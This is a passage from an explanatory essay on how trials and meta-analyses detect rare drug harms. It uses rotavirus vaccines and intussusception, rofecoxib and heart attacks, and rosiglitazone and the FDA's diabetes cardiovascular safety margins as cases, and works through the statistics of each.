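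The trial expected only eight cases, so it had to avoid missing any. Staff contacted every family 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and every six weeks after that until a year from the first dose. A computer or manual system reminded them when a contact was due. Merck chose sites for their ability to find and treat intussusception rather than for the number of infants they could enrol, and a committee that didn't know who had received the vaccine reviewed every suspected case. More than 99.9% of infants completed the safety follow-up. Few of the drug trials in the previous section checked for harms nearly as thoroughly. It was feasible here because everyone knew which harm to look for.

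The results at 60,000 infants did not meet the margin, so Merck enrolled another 10,000. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (Vesikari, Matson and colleagues, 2006) reported six cases of the bowel obstruction among 34,035 vaccinated infants within 42 days of a dose and five among 34,003 on placebo. After adjustment for the staged design, the relative risk was 1.6 (confidence interval 0.4 to 6.4). Over a year, there were 12 cases on the vaccine and 15 on placebo. The vaccine reduced hospital admissions and emergency visits for the rotavirus types it contained by 94.5%.

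REST met its safety criterion, but the 42-day counts were weaker evidence than they looked. The difference between six and five cases is 0.3 per 10,000 infants, with a rough 95% interval from 1.6 fewer cases per 10,000 to 2.2 more, which includes RotaShield's excess. The seven-day boundary was more reassuring, because RotaShield's cases had clustered soon after vaccination and REST finished without a similar cluster. Neither result could rule out a smaller harm. Yet in VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus* in 2006, Merck's Mark Feinberg said intussusception was "likely a Rotashield-specific issue."

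### A million doses

In 2011 researchers in Australia and Mexico reported that intussusception was more common in the week after vaccination with RotaTeq or its competitor Rotarix. An American study of 786,725 RotaTeq doses, published in 2012, found no significant increase but could not rule out an excess of up to 1.5 per 100,000 first doses. The FDA commissioned a larger study because of the foreign findings and doubts about the power of the American studies. It was done through Mini-Sentinel, the FDA's pilot programme for active surveillance, using the records of three health insurers. The resulting paper, *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* (Yih, Lieu and colleagues, 2013), covered 1,277,556 doses of RotaTeq, including 507,874 first doses.

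The main analysis used only vaccinated infants who had intussusception, and compared the first three weeks after a dose with the following three. Each infant served as its own control, so sex, ethnicity and chronic illness could not distort the comparison. After first doses there were eight cases in days 1 to 21 and three in days 22 to 42, a ratio of 2.7. But infants are older in the second period, and the background rate of intussusception rises quickly at that age. Correcting for this raised the relative risk to 4.2, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 16.

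If the risk was 4.2 times the background, about six of the eight cases were due to the vaccine. The researchers could check medical charts for only 78% of possible cases, so they divided those six by 78% of the first doses. This gave an excess of 1.5 cases per 100,000 first doses (confidence interval 0.2 to 3.2), roughly a seventh of the consensus figure for RotaShield. They found no significant increase after the second or third dose.

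The estimate depends on very few infants. When Yih and colleagues added less certain diagnoses, the relative risk for the three weeks fell to 2.7 and was no longer significant. The increase in the first week alone remained significant under most such changes, but not when they made several unfavourable assumptions at once. They also considered whether doctors might look harder for intussusception in a recently vaccinated infant. For this to produce a significant result, doctors would have had to miss more than 70% of the cases in the later period, which seems unlikely. The Australian and Mexican findings also suggest an increase, so a real but small excess is the best explanation.

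REST could not have detected an excess of 1.5 per 100,000, which means about half an extra case among its 34,035 vaccinated infants, compared with nearly eight among 507,874. A conventional trial with 80% power would need about 820,000 infants per arm, even if investigators counted only the three weeks after the first dose. Mini-Sentinel was also too small to establish whether Rotarix raised the risk. It included 53,638 first doses of Rotarix, with one case in the three weeks afterwards and none in the next three. A secondary analysis suggested a risk after the second dose, based on three cases. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014), the journal version of the study, describes the Rotarix analysis as underpowered.

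### The cost of acting on a rare harm

When monitoring detects a harm of 1 in 10,000, officials may withdraw the product, which can do more damage than the harm itself. At the time, rotavirus killed 20 to 40 American children a year and put more than 50,000 in hospital, according to CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, giving RotaShield to all of the roughly 4 million infants born each year would have caused about 400 cases of intussusception. Peter and Myers cite a death rate of 0.3% for the condition in developed countries, which implies about one death. Even in the United States, RotaShield would probably have prevented many more deaths and hospital stays than it caused.

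The withdrawal is still defensible in the United States. The first estimates of the excess risk of bowel obstruction were as high as 1 in 2,500, parents who saw a vaccine injure healthy infants might have refused other vaccines, and most American children with rotavirus recover with treatment. But these reasons depend on how people weigh an injury from a vaccine against an injury from a virus, and on how much they trust health officials. They are much weaker where rotavirus kills 1 child in 200 or 300.

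In a country where 54% of children with intussusception die, the highest figure that Peter and Myers report for developing countries, one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants would mean 5.4 deaths per 100,000. Parashar and colleagues estimated that 1 child in 293 worldwide died of rotavirus by the age of five, or 341 per 100,000. If RotaShield had prevented just 2% of those deaths, it would have saved more lives than it took. According to VAX Report, the bioethicist Charles Weijer reached a similar conclusion at the time. He calculated that the vaccine would have caused at most 2,000 to 3,000 deaths a year, compared with 600,000 from rotavirus, and he called it "imperialistic" to apply the American standard in poor countries.

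The advisory committee had written that its decision might not apply where rotavirus was a greater burden. But Wyeth stopped making the vaccine, so other countries had little chance to decide differently. In *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, Bhan and Green (2011) call the withdrawal prudent in the United States but argue that the failure to test and use RotaShield elsewhere may have led to millions of deaths.

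That number is probably too high. Clark, Tate and colleagues (2019), in *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination*, used a model to estimate that today's vaccines could prevent 38% of rotavirus deaths in 135 low- and middle-income countries. If every country had introduced RotaShield in 1999 and it had worked as well, it would have saved about 1.3 million lives in eight years. Actual adoption would have been far slower. By July 2011, five years after RotaTeq was licensed, no low-income country had added a rotavirus vaccine to its national programme, partly because of cost. Nobody had tested RotaShield's efficacy in Africa or Asia, where oral vaccines often work less well. Even if RotaShield had saved only a small fraction of those 1.3 million lives, it would have prevented many more deaths than it could plausibly have caused.

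Trials like REST have the same problem. Requiring 60,000 infants makes a vaccine slower and more expensive to develop, and Merck ran the trial only where it was confident that doctors could detect and treat intussusception. That protected the infants who took part, but it left the countries with the most rotavirus deaths waiting for evidence of their own. India instead licensed a domestic vaccine, Rotavac, in 2014 after trials too small to assess intussusception. Researchers looked for intussusception as three states introduced the vaccine, and *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* reports no increase.

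Health authorities have also reacted differently to the small excess of intussusception with the newer vaccines. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines*, a 2021 review, reports an excess of 1 to 6 cases per 100,000 infants in high- and middle-income countries and notes that the overall recommendations did not change. Clark and colleagues estimate that the vaccines prevent 369 rotavirus deaths for each death they cause through intussusception. Later studies in Africa found no significant increase, but they don't deserve equal weight. In a study of seven countries, the confidence interval for the relative risk in the week after a first dose had an upper limit of 1.16, well below the roughly sixfold increase that Clark and colleagues calculated by pooling studies from around the world. In a South African study, the interval ran from 0.09 to 37, which is too wide to rule out a sixfold increase.

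## Rofecoxib and heart attacks

RotaShield's trials recorded too few cases of intussusception to reveal the harm. The largest trial of the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, did find a statistically significant excess of heart attacks, yet the drug stayed on sale for nearly four more years. In *Failing the Public Health* (2004), the cardiologist Eric Topol writes that the FDA approved it in May 1999 and that more than 80 million patients had taken it by the time Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004.

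### A trial designed to count ulcers

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two forms of the enzyme cyclooxygenase (COX). COX-2 promotes inflammation, while COX-1 protects the stomach lining and helps platelets, the cells that start blood clots, stick together. Rofecoxib blocks mainly COX-2, so it should relieve pain with less damage to the stomach. Merck tested this in the VIGOR trial (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research), which assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months. The main outcome was any confirmed ulcer, bleed, perforation or obstruction in the stomach or upper bowel.

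In November 2000, Bombardier, Laine and colleagues reported in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* that 56 patients on rofecoxib and 121 on naproxen had upper gastrointestinal events, or 2.1 and 4.5 per 100 patient-years. The relative risk was 0.5 (confidence interval 0.3 to 0.6), and the two drugs relieved arthritis equally well. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen.

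VIGOR had more than 99% power to detect a halving of stomach and bowel events, but only about 13% power to detect a doubling of heart attacks, if we take the naproxen group's counts as the background rate. With four heart attacks in the naproxen group, the difference would be significant only if the rofecoxib group had at least 13. VIGOR therefore probably overestimated the harm, but an overestimated harm can still be real.

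### The naproxen explanation

Bombardier and colleagues described the result as a lower rate of heart attacks on naproxen. They divided the rofecoxib rate by the naproxen rate for stomach and bowel events, but did the reverse for heart attacks. This gave a relative risk of 0.2 (0.1 to 0.7) and made the harm from rofecoxib look like a benefit of naproxen.

They had a biological reason to think naproxen might prevent heart attacks, because it stops platelets from sticking together and rofecoxib does not. The investigators had anticipated a difference of this kind, and independent committees reviewed cardiovascular events for a future meta-analysis, although the design included no separate analysis of them in VIGOR. But biology alone could not settle the question, because there was also a biological reason to suspect rofecoxib. It reduces the body's production of prostacyclin, a substance that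 widens blood vessels and discourages clots. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, a reply defending Merck, points out that the company gave the FDA its prostacyclin study before approval, and that its outside advisers also considered data suggesting that such drugs might protect the heart.

The size of the difference was more informative. The full data, which the FDA made public in February 2001, included 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and four on naproxen, a relative risk of 5.00 (confidence interval 1.68 to 20.13). If rofecoxib had no effect, naproxen must have prevented 80% of heart attacks, or 40% at the lower limit of the interval. Later observational studies suggest that naproxen prevents about 14%, and at most 25%. Even assuming that it prevents 14%, a split of 20 to 4 is about 34 times as probable if rofecoxib doubles the risk as if it has no effect. Someone who had thought a doubling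 30% likely should then have thought it about 94% likely.

Most of the evidence in that calculation was unavailable in 2000, since 10 of the 11 observational studies appeared in 2002 or later. But the reassuring explanation depended on naproxen protecting the heart, and no large placebo-controlled trial had shown any such effect.

Per 1,000 patients treated for a year, those on rofecoxib had about 24 fewer stomach and bowel events, including eight fewer severe ones, and about six more heart attacks than those on the other drug. Patients choosing between the two drugs could weigh these differences without knowing why the heart attack rates differed. The explanation did matter to patients choosing between rofecoxib and a third painkiller, or none.

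The published VIGOR paper included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib. In *Expression of Concern*, an editorial in the same journal, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) revealed that at least two of the paper's authors had known about the other three more than four months before publication. According to CMAJ, Merck replied that these heart attacks came after a cut-off date set in advance. Leaving them out lowered the overall relative risk only from 5.00 to 4.25.

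The omission mattered more for a second reassurance in the paper. About 4% of patients had heart conditions for which they should have been taking aspirin but were not, and they accounted for 38% of the heart attacks. Bombardier and colleagues reported that the difference among everyone else was not significant, based on nine heart attacks against four. With the missing cases, the counts become 12 and four, a relative risk of 3.00 with an interval from 0.91 to 12.78. The difference is still not significant, but this gives little reason to think that patients without heart disease were safe.

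### Pooling the trials in order of date

Most rofecoxib trials were far too small to show on their own whether the drug affected the risk of heart attacks. In the arthritis trials, the typical heart attack rate in the comparison groups was 1.45 per 1,000 patient-years. At that rate, about 0.03 heart attacks would be expected among 200 people taking placebo for six weeks.

A meta-analysis combines such trials by taking a weighted average of the logarithms of their relative risks. Each trial's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, which for rare events is roughly

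1/a + 1/b

where a and b are the numbers of events in the two arms. VIGOR's 20 and four give 0.30, and so a weight of 3.3. A trial with three heart attacks against one gives 1.33, and a weight of 0.75. (Trials with no events in either arm need separate treatment, a problem that became important with the diabetes drug rosiglitazone.) In a cumulative meta-analysis, researchers add the trials in order of date and recalculate the average after each one. The result shows when the evidence of harm became strong, provided someone had been looking.

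Five weeks after the withdrawal, Peter Jüni and colleagues published *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), which pooled 18 trials in patients with arthritis or back pain, using FDA files as well as published papers. Before VIGOR, the trials included 5,193 patients and 16 heart attacks, with no sign of an excess with rofecoxib. By the end of 2000, there were 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk was 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33). A year later, with 64 heart attacks, it was 2.24 (1.24 to 4.02). They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

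Jüni's team relied heavily on VIGOR, which supplied 24 of the 64 heart attacks in their analysis. Without VIGOR, the relative risk is about 1.6, with a rough interval from 0.8 to 3.2. The pooled relative risk was 2.93 (1.36 to 6.33) against naproxen and 1.04 (0.34 to 3.12) against placebo. The team found no significant difference between these two results and took this as evidence against the explanation that naproxen protected patients from heart attacks. But with so few events, their test had little power to detect a difference. A better argument against that explanation is the size of the protective effect naproxen would have needed. Recalculating after every trial also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced tests of a harmless drug at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

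Placebo-controlled trials avoid the naproxen question. Joseph Ross and colleagues pooled all 30 that Merck conducted before September 2004, with 20,152 patients, and counted deaths from any cause together with heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by clots. With data up to December 2000, the relative risk was 2.18 (0.93 to 5.81). It was 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) by June 2001, 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80) by April 2002 and 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76) by September 2004. Six of the trials were unpublished and became known through lawsuits. According to MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?*, these six included 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe, the trial that led to the drug's withdrawal.

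All of Ross's team had worked as consultants for people suing Merck. Rogers mentioned this in *Nothing is more important than patient safety*, a letter from the company to the *Irish Times*, and objected that the team had ignored expert review of the events and had included electrocutions, infections and injuries. But unrelated deaths usually pull a relative risk towards 1, so they are more likely to hide a real harm than to suggest a false one. Expert review also made little difference in APPROVe. Investigators reported 77 serious clotting events on rofecoxib and 44 on placebo, and reviewers confirmed 46 and 26, but the relative risk was about 1.9 either way.

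Merck's pooled analyses had found no significant excess of cardiovascular events compared with placebo, possibly because they combined heart attacks with outcomes that rofecoxib may not have affected. In Jüni's data, the relative risk was 2.24 for heart attacks, 1.02 for strokes, and 1.55 for a broad measure that included both.

### APPROVe and the 18-month claim

Merck did not run a long placebo-controlled trial in patients with pain because, it said, patients would be hard to enrol. Pink Sheet reports that it instead added cardiovascular outcomes to trials of rofecoxib for other conditions. One of these, APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx), tested whether three years of treatment would prevent new growths in the bowel.

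*Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported that in the APPROVe trial, 46 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had confirmed clotting events, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11). APPROVe had a third as many patients as VIGOR. But it treated them for about two and a half years on average and counted strokes and other clots as well as heart attacks, so it had a little over 80% power to detect a doubling of risk. The trial had no formal rule for stopping because of harm, but its safety board recommended stopping it about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug.

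The paper reported that the increased risk became apparent only after 18 months. There were 22 events on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo in the first 18 months, then 24 on rofecoxib and six on placebo. But the relative risk for the first 18 months was 1.18 with a confidence interval up to 2.15, which does not rule out an early doubling of risk. Much of the later difference also came from the placebo group, whose rate fell from 1.13 to 0.38 events per 100 patient-years while the rofecoxib rate rose from 1.33 to 1.71. If the placebo rate had stayed at 1.13, the later relative risk would have been about 1.5 instead of 4.45.

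Bresalier and colleagues counted events only up to 14 days after a patient's last dose, and 32% of patients stopped rofecoxib early, compared with 25% on placebo. Twenty-five patients on rofecoxib and seven on placebo stopped because of high blood pressure. If those who stopped were at higher risk of a heart attack, the count left out later heart attacks among the people most likely to have them. HealthDay reports that the statistician Stephen Lagakos warned of bias from this unequal dropout, and that the cardiologist Steven Nissen said a newly released report showed the two groups diverging within four to six months. In 2006 the journal corrected the paper, and its statistical consultant wrote that the data could not show that shorter courses were safe. Merck stood by the 18-month figure, according to Physician's First Watch (2006).

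Later evidence favoured the critics. In VICTOR, a trial in patients with bowel cancer, 15 patients on rofecoxib and six on placebo had clotting events after a median of seven to eight months of treatment. Patient Care's *Vioxx Trouble Started Early and Stayed Late* (2007) gives the relative risk as 2.66 (1.03 to 6.86), which was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other risk factors. Merck urged caution about the trial, which had ended early. The APPROVe investigators then followed most of their patients for at least a year after treatment. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) reports 59 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on rofecoxib and 34 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.79 (1.17 to 2.73) that changed little over time. The data are consistent with an early rise in risk, but there were too few events to date it precisely.

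The 18-month claim also depends on the naproxen explanation being true. VIGOR lasted about nine months for most patients, so if rofecoxib caused any of the excess heart attacks in the trial, the risk began well before 18 months.

### What was knowable, and when

Merck said it had monitored the trials continuously and saw no excess risk compared with placebo until APPROVe, after which it withdrew the drug within a week. Merck had some support. *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?* (2005), a commentary in the Norwegian medical journal, cites the Swedish medicines agency's view that Jüni's team had left out relevant data and that no earlier controlled trials indicated a difference from placebo. KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn* reported that an FDA official called the accusations in the *Lancet* editorial accompanying Jüni's study "flat-out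 wrong".

Merck and its critics were partly applying different standards. Merck looked for a demonstrated excess of harm over placebo, which Ross's pooled data did not show until 2001 or 2002. The critics thought probable harm was enough, and VIGOR had made harm probable by early 2001. The critics' standard suits this drug better because patients had other painkillers. Most would have lost little from a false alarm, although those prone to ulcers would have lost a real benefit.

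Patient records might have provided another early warning. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, searched British records for heart attacks, strokes and heart failure. When they compared each patient's rofecoxib use just before the event with the same patient's earlier use, they found a significant excess within two years of the drug's launch, with a relative risk of 3.94 (1.88 to 8.25). But use of a new drug grows after launch, so patients are more likely to be taking it just before an event than earlier, even if the drug is harmless. Comparing patients who had these events with similar patients who did not avoids this problem. In that comparison, an excess took three years to appear, and the relative risk was 1.46 (1.18 to 1.81).

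### What pooling can and cannot repair

If Merck and the FDA had pooled every placebo-controlled trial of rofecoxib as it finished, they could have made up for the shortage of events in each one and had statistically significant evidence of harm more than two years before the drug was withdrawn.

But pooling could not fill gaps in the data. Jüni's team excluded 14 otherwise suitable trials because no cardiovascular data were available. Many Merck trials also had no plan to analyse deaths after patients stopped the drug. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) could study such deaths in the company's Alzheimer's trials because those trials kept following most patients. Pooling also cannot extend the period that the trials covered. A hundred six-week trials would estimate the risk in the first six weeks precisely but provide no information about the third year.

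Most of the arthritis trials also admitted few people with heart disease, while more than 40% of rofecoxib users in Tennessee's Medicaid programme had a history of it. Heart attacks were eight times as common in that programme as in the trials. Jüni's team applied the same relative risk to both groups and estimated one extra heart attack a year for every 556 patients like those in the trials, and for every 70 like those in Tennessee.

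## Rosiglitazone, and trials ordered to rule out one harm

SmithKline Beecham began selling the diabetes drug rosiglitazone as Avandia in 1999, the year rofecoxib reached the market, and became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in a merger the next year. VIGOR had found a clear excess of heart attacks with rofecoxib, but no single trial found one with rosiglitazone. The suspicion that rosiglitazone caused heart attacks came from pooling dozens of trials, most with few heart attacks or none, and the result depended on the method of pooling. The FDA responded by reversing the burden of proof for every new type 2 diabetes drug.

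### Approval on blood sugar

In type 2 diabetes, high blood sugar damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years, but cardiovascular disease causes more than 65% of deaths among people with diabetes, according to *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007). Yet a developer could win approval for a drug by showing that it lowered HbA1c, a blood marker of average blood sugar over the past few months. *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), the FDA's guidance for developers, cites long trials to support this surrogate endpoint. In those trials, better control of blood sugar protected the eyes, kidneys and nerves. The evidence that it protected the heart was much weaker. In the ACCORD trial, 257 patients died when doctors aimed for near-normal blood sugar, compared with 203 when they accepted higher levels.

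Trials measuring HbA1c typically lasted three to six months and could be small. If HbA1c varies between patients with a standard deviation of 1 point and a drug lowers it by half a point, 63 people per arm give 80% power. In a later trial of rosiglitazone, the comparison group had about 4.6 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, or 2.3 per 1,000 people in six months. Nissen and Wolski later estimated that rosiglitazone increased heart attacks by 43%. Detecting an increase of that size in a six-month trial, with the same power, would take about 45,000 people per arm. With 63 people per arm, there would be about one heart attack for every three trials.

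Developers also tended to enrol people with fairly healthy hearts. An FDA background paper (2018) describes three diabetes drugs tested before the rules changed. Only 3% to 13% of patients in the main trials of saxagliptin had a history of coronary artery disease, and the trials of liraglutide excluded anyone with significant cardiovascular disease.

### Forty-two trials and 158 heart attacks

Nissen and Wolski gathered trials from journals, FDA files and GSK's public registry. They found 42 suitable trials that lasted more than 24 weeks and recorded at least one heart attack or cardiovascular death. There were 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among 12,283 on placebo or other drugs. The odds ratio, which for rare events is almost the same as the relative risk, was 1.43 (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). For cardiovascular deaths it was 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74), based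 on 39 deaths in the rosiglitazone group and 22 in the comparison group.

Anyone who divides those totals will get a different answer: 5.5 heart attacks per 1,000 patients on rosiglitazone and 5.9 per 1,000 on the alternatives. The crude rates mislead because the trials differed in length and in how they divided their patients. Many short trials put more people on rosiglitazone than on the alternative. ADOPT, which ran for years and so gave patients longer to have heart attacks, had twice as many people on the alternatives. Nissen and Wolski therefore compared patients only within each trial, using the Peto method:

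log odds ratio = Σ(O − E) / ΣV

For each trial, O is the number of heart attacks among patients on rosiglitazone, E is the number expected among them if the drug is harmless, and V is the variance of O. In ADOPT, a third of the patients took rosiglitazone, so E is a third of all the heart attacks in the trial.

A trial without heart attacks has O, E and V all equal to zero, so it adds nothing to either sum. Nissen and Wolski left out six trials for this reason. In *Rosiglitazone*, Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) found 12 eligible trials with no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths and tested the effect of including them. They used the risk difference, the rate on the drug minus the rate without it, which is zero in a trial without events and can still be used. With all 54 trials, the P value for the increase in heart attacks was 0.06 instead of 0.03.

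Another way to keep such trials is to add half an event to each arm, but this can bias the result. Suppose 200 people take a drug, 100 take placebo, and nobody has a heart attack. Adding half an event to each arm makes the drug appear to halve the risk. Even when Friedrich and colleagues used this correction only in trials with events in only one arm, standard pooling methods gave no significant increase. Corrections in proportion to the size of each arm, and exact methods that need no correction, gave results close to the original ones. When the team kept only comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the only difference between the arms, the evidence of harm became stronger, with P values of 0.01 for heart attacks and 0.03 for cardiovascular deaths.

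Leaving out the trials with no heart attacks was reasonable for estimating a relative risk, because they give no information about the ratio of risks between the arms. Those trials do matter for the absolute risk, because any excess among their participants must be small. P values of 0.03 and 0.06 represent nearly the same strength of evidence. Regulators had reason to worry about rosiglitazone under either method, but 158 heart attacks were too few for any method to provide firm proof.

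The quality of the data was a more serious problem. Most of the trials had no independent committee to check reported heart attacks, and Nissen and Wolski had only GSK's summaries. Patients on the alternatives were also more likely to drop out because of high blood sugar, so investigators had less time to record their heart attacks. This would exaggerate the harm from rosiglitazone.

Researchers later obtained records for individual patients. In *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared these records with GSK's summaries for 29 trials. In 26 of those trials, the records contained more heart attacks than the summaries. Using 33 trials with individual records, they estimated an odds ratio of 1.17 for heart attacks (0.92 to 1.51) and 1.54 for heart failure (1.14 to 2.09). Including trials with no events made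 little difference.

### RECORD

A large trial designed to measure cardiovascular harm was already under way in 2007. European regulators had requested it when they approved rosiglitazone in 2000, according to the review *Thiazolidinediones*. The trial, RECORD, enrolled 4,447 people whose blood sugar was too high on one of two older drugs, metformin or a sulfonylurea. Half added rosiglitazone to the drug they were taking, and half added the other older drug. Home, Pocock and colleagues (2007) published interim results in *Rosiglitazone Evaluated for Cardiovascular Outcomes* a few weeks after the pooled analysis. They acknowledged that the data were insufficient to determine whether rosiglitazone caused heart attacks.

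The main outcome was any hospital stay or death from cardiovascular causes, and the safety margin was 1.20. *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* (Home, Pocock and colleagues, 2009) reported the final results. After an average of 5.5 years, 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 on the older drugs had had such an event. The hazard ratio, a relative risk that takes account of when events happen, was 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16), which met the margin because the upper limit was below 1.20. For heart attacks alone, there were 64 cases on rosiglitazone and 56 on the older drugs, a hazard ratio of 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) (Healio, 2009). That interval includes both no effect and the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski had estimated.

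Stegenga calls the main outcome "gerrymandered" because it mixed the suspected harm with many hospital stays that neither treatment caused. The investigators had finished enrolling patients in 2003, although he presents RECORD as GSK's attempt to disprove evidence that had built up by 2007. His statistical point is sound. If rosiglitazone had raised heart attacks by 43% and affected nothing else, the main outcome would have risen by only about 7%. Given the numbers recorded in the trial, it had roughly 54% power to detect such a harm by counting heart attacks and 15% by counting the main outcome. A drug with this effect would still have had about a 30% chance of meeting the margin.

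The heart failure results illustrate this dilution. Heart failure led to hospital admission or death in 61 patients on rosiglitazone and 29 on the older drugs, a hazard ratio of 2.10 (1.35 to 3.27). These events counted toward the main outcome, yet its totals were almost identical in the two groups. A broad outcome cannot show whether a drug causes heart attacks, though there is a case for using one, since patients want to avoid every kind of hospital stay and a benefit of one kind may offset a harm of another.

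RECORD also had far fewer main-outcome events than its designers had assumed, about 2.6% of patients a year instead of 11%. Only about one patient in six had ischaemic heart disease at the start, and one in 20 had already had a heart attack.

The third criticism was that doctors and patients knew who was taking rosiglitazone, which could influence whether a doctor sent a patient with chest pain to hospital or reported a possible heart attack. The committee that judged the events did not know, but it could judge only the cases that reached it. A blog post from NEJM quotes an FDA reviewer's opinion that the design "irreparably hampers its ability to characterize definitively the CV risk". Patients also stopped taking their assigned drugs, but the main analysis still counted them in their original groups. Singh and Loke warn that this can be falsely reassuring in an unblinded safety trial, because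 the groups become more alike as people switch.

### How regulators changed their minds

In July 2007 an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased cardiac risk, and the FDA added a prominent warning to the label that year. *Diabetes treatments and risk of heart failure, cardiovascular disease* recounts that authorities in Europe, India, New Zealand and South Africa took the drug off the market in 2010 and 2011. The FDA kept it available but restricted who could receive it.

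Researchers at Duke University then reviewed RECORD's events again and got much the same result. One FDA reviewer called the new review comprehensive, but another, Thomas Marciniak, adamantly disagreed, according to MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data*. In November 2013 the FDA decided to lift most of the restrictions. Its head of drug evaluation, Janet Woodcock, said that "our level of concern is considerably reduced", according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). The FDA ended the last special requirements in 2015, explaining that the data had not demonstrated a higher risk of heart attack than with metformin and a sulfonylurea (FDA, 2015).

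That statement is weaker than it may seem, because the second review made RECORD's count more trustworthy but could not add heart attacks to it. Combining RECORD's final estimate with Nissen and Wolski's, weighted by precision, gives a relative risk of heart attack of 1.29 (1.01 to 1.64). The individual records suggest a smaller increase that chance could explain. Rosiglitazone clearly causes heart failure. It may also cause some heart attacks, but nobody has run a trial large enough to establish whether it does.

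### Reversing the burden of proof

Critics of rosiglitazone had to prove harm, but in December 2008 the FDA told developers of new type 2 diabetes drugs that they would have to rule it out. Before approval, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for relative cardiovascular risk had to be below 1.8. If it was still above 1.3, the developer would generally have to run another trial after approval to bring it below 1.3. Merck had accepted a safety margin for one vaccine in REST, but the FDA's rule covered every new drug for type 2 diabetes, even if earlier trials had raised no suspicion of harm.

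The number of events needed follows from the formula for the standard error in the previous section. If two equal arms have D events in total, evenly split, the variance of the log relative risk is about 2/D + 2/D, so its standard error is 2/√D. The upper limit lies 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. If the drug has no effect, the estimate will be less than 1.28 standard errors above zero in 90% of trials. For a harmless drug to have a 90% chance of passing, the margin must therefore be at least 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors from zero on the log scale:

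(1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√D = ln(margin)

D = 4(1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln margin)²

With unrounded multipliers, this gives 122 events for a margin of 1.8 and 611 for a margin of 1.3. The formula doesn't include the number of patients, so a developer can reach 611 events by following many people briefly, fewer people for longer, or people who are more likely to have a heart attack.

With 122 events, a drug meets the 1.8 limit only if its observed relative risk is below about 1.26. With 611 events, it meets the 1.3 limit only if its observed relative risk is below about 1.11. A drug that truly raises the risk by 30% has roughly a 44% chance of meeting the 1.8 limit but only a 2.5% chance of meeting the 1.3 limit. The FDA also warned that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the confidence interval was below 1.8.

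The programmes for saxagliptin, liraglutide and alogliptin, designed before the rule, had recorded 40, 38 and 18 cardiovascular events. Even if alogliptin's 18 had been split evenly between equal arms, the upper confidence limit for the risk ratio would have been about 2.5. With so few events, a programme could hardly show a statistically significant harm under the old approach or rule one out under the new one.

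A safety margin makes it harder for a drug to pass on the basis of a small trial, but it does not prevent diluted results. Irrelevant events, missed doses and switching between drugs all pull the estimate towards no difference, which helps a harmful drug pass. The FDA guarded against some of this by asking for independent committees that did not know who had received the drug, and for outcomes centred on cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke. It also asked developers to include older and sicker patients.

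### What the diabetes trials found

By 2018, developers had completed trials of eight drugs under the rule, and none of the trials showed an increase in major cardiovascular events. The largest of the three follow-up trials for those earlier drugs, SAVOR-TIMI, tested saxagliptin in 16,492 people, nearly 80% of whom had cardiovascular disease. There were 1,222 events in that trial, 1,302 in the liraglutide trial and 621 in the alogliptin trial.

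Some of the drugs turned out to protect patients. Liraglutide reduced major cardiovascular events, as did semaglutide in SUSTAIN-6, a trial planned around 122 events and the 1.8 margin. In *Empagliflozin, Cardiovascular Outcomes, and Mortality in Type 2 Diabetes*, Zinman, Wanner and colleagues (2015) reported that 3.7% of patients on empagliflozin died of cardiovascular causes over about three years, compared with 5.9% on placebo, and that fewer were admitted to hospital with heart failure. AJMC's *Deeper Dive Into Rosiglitazone Data Reveals Link to CV Risk* describes the heart failure result as a surprise that led manufacturers to test such drugs as heart failure treatments.

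These discoveries were a by-product of giving trials enough power to detect harm. A trial with 611 events also has about 79% power to detect a 20% reduction in risk. The short trials of HbA1c could not have shown whether a drug prevented heart attacks or caused them.

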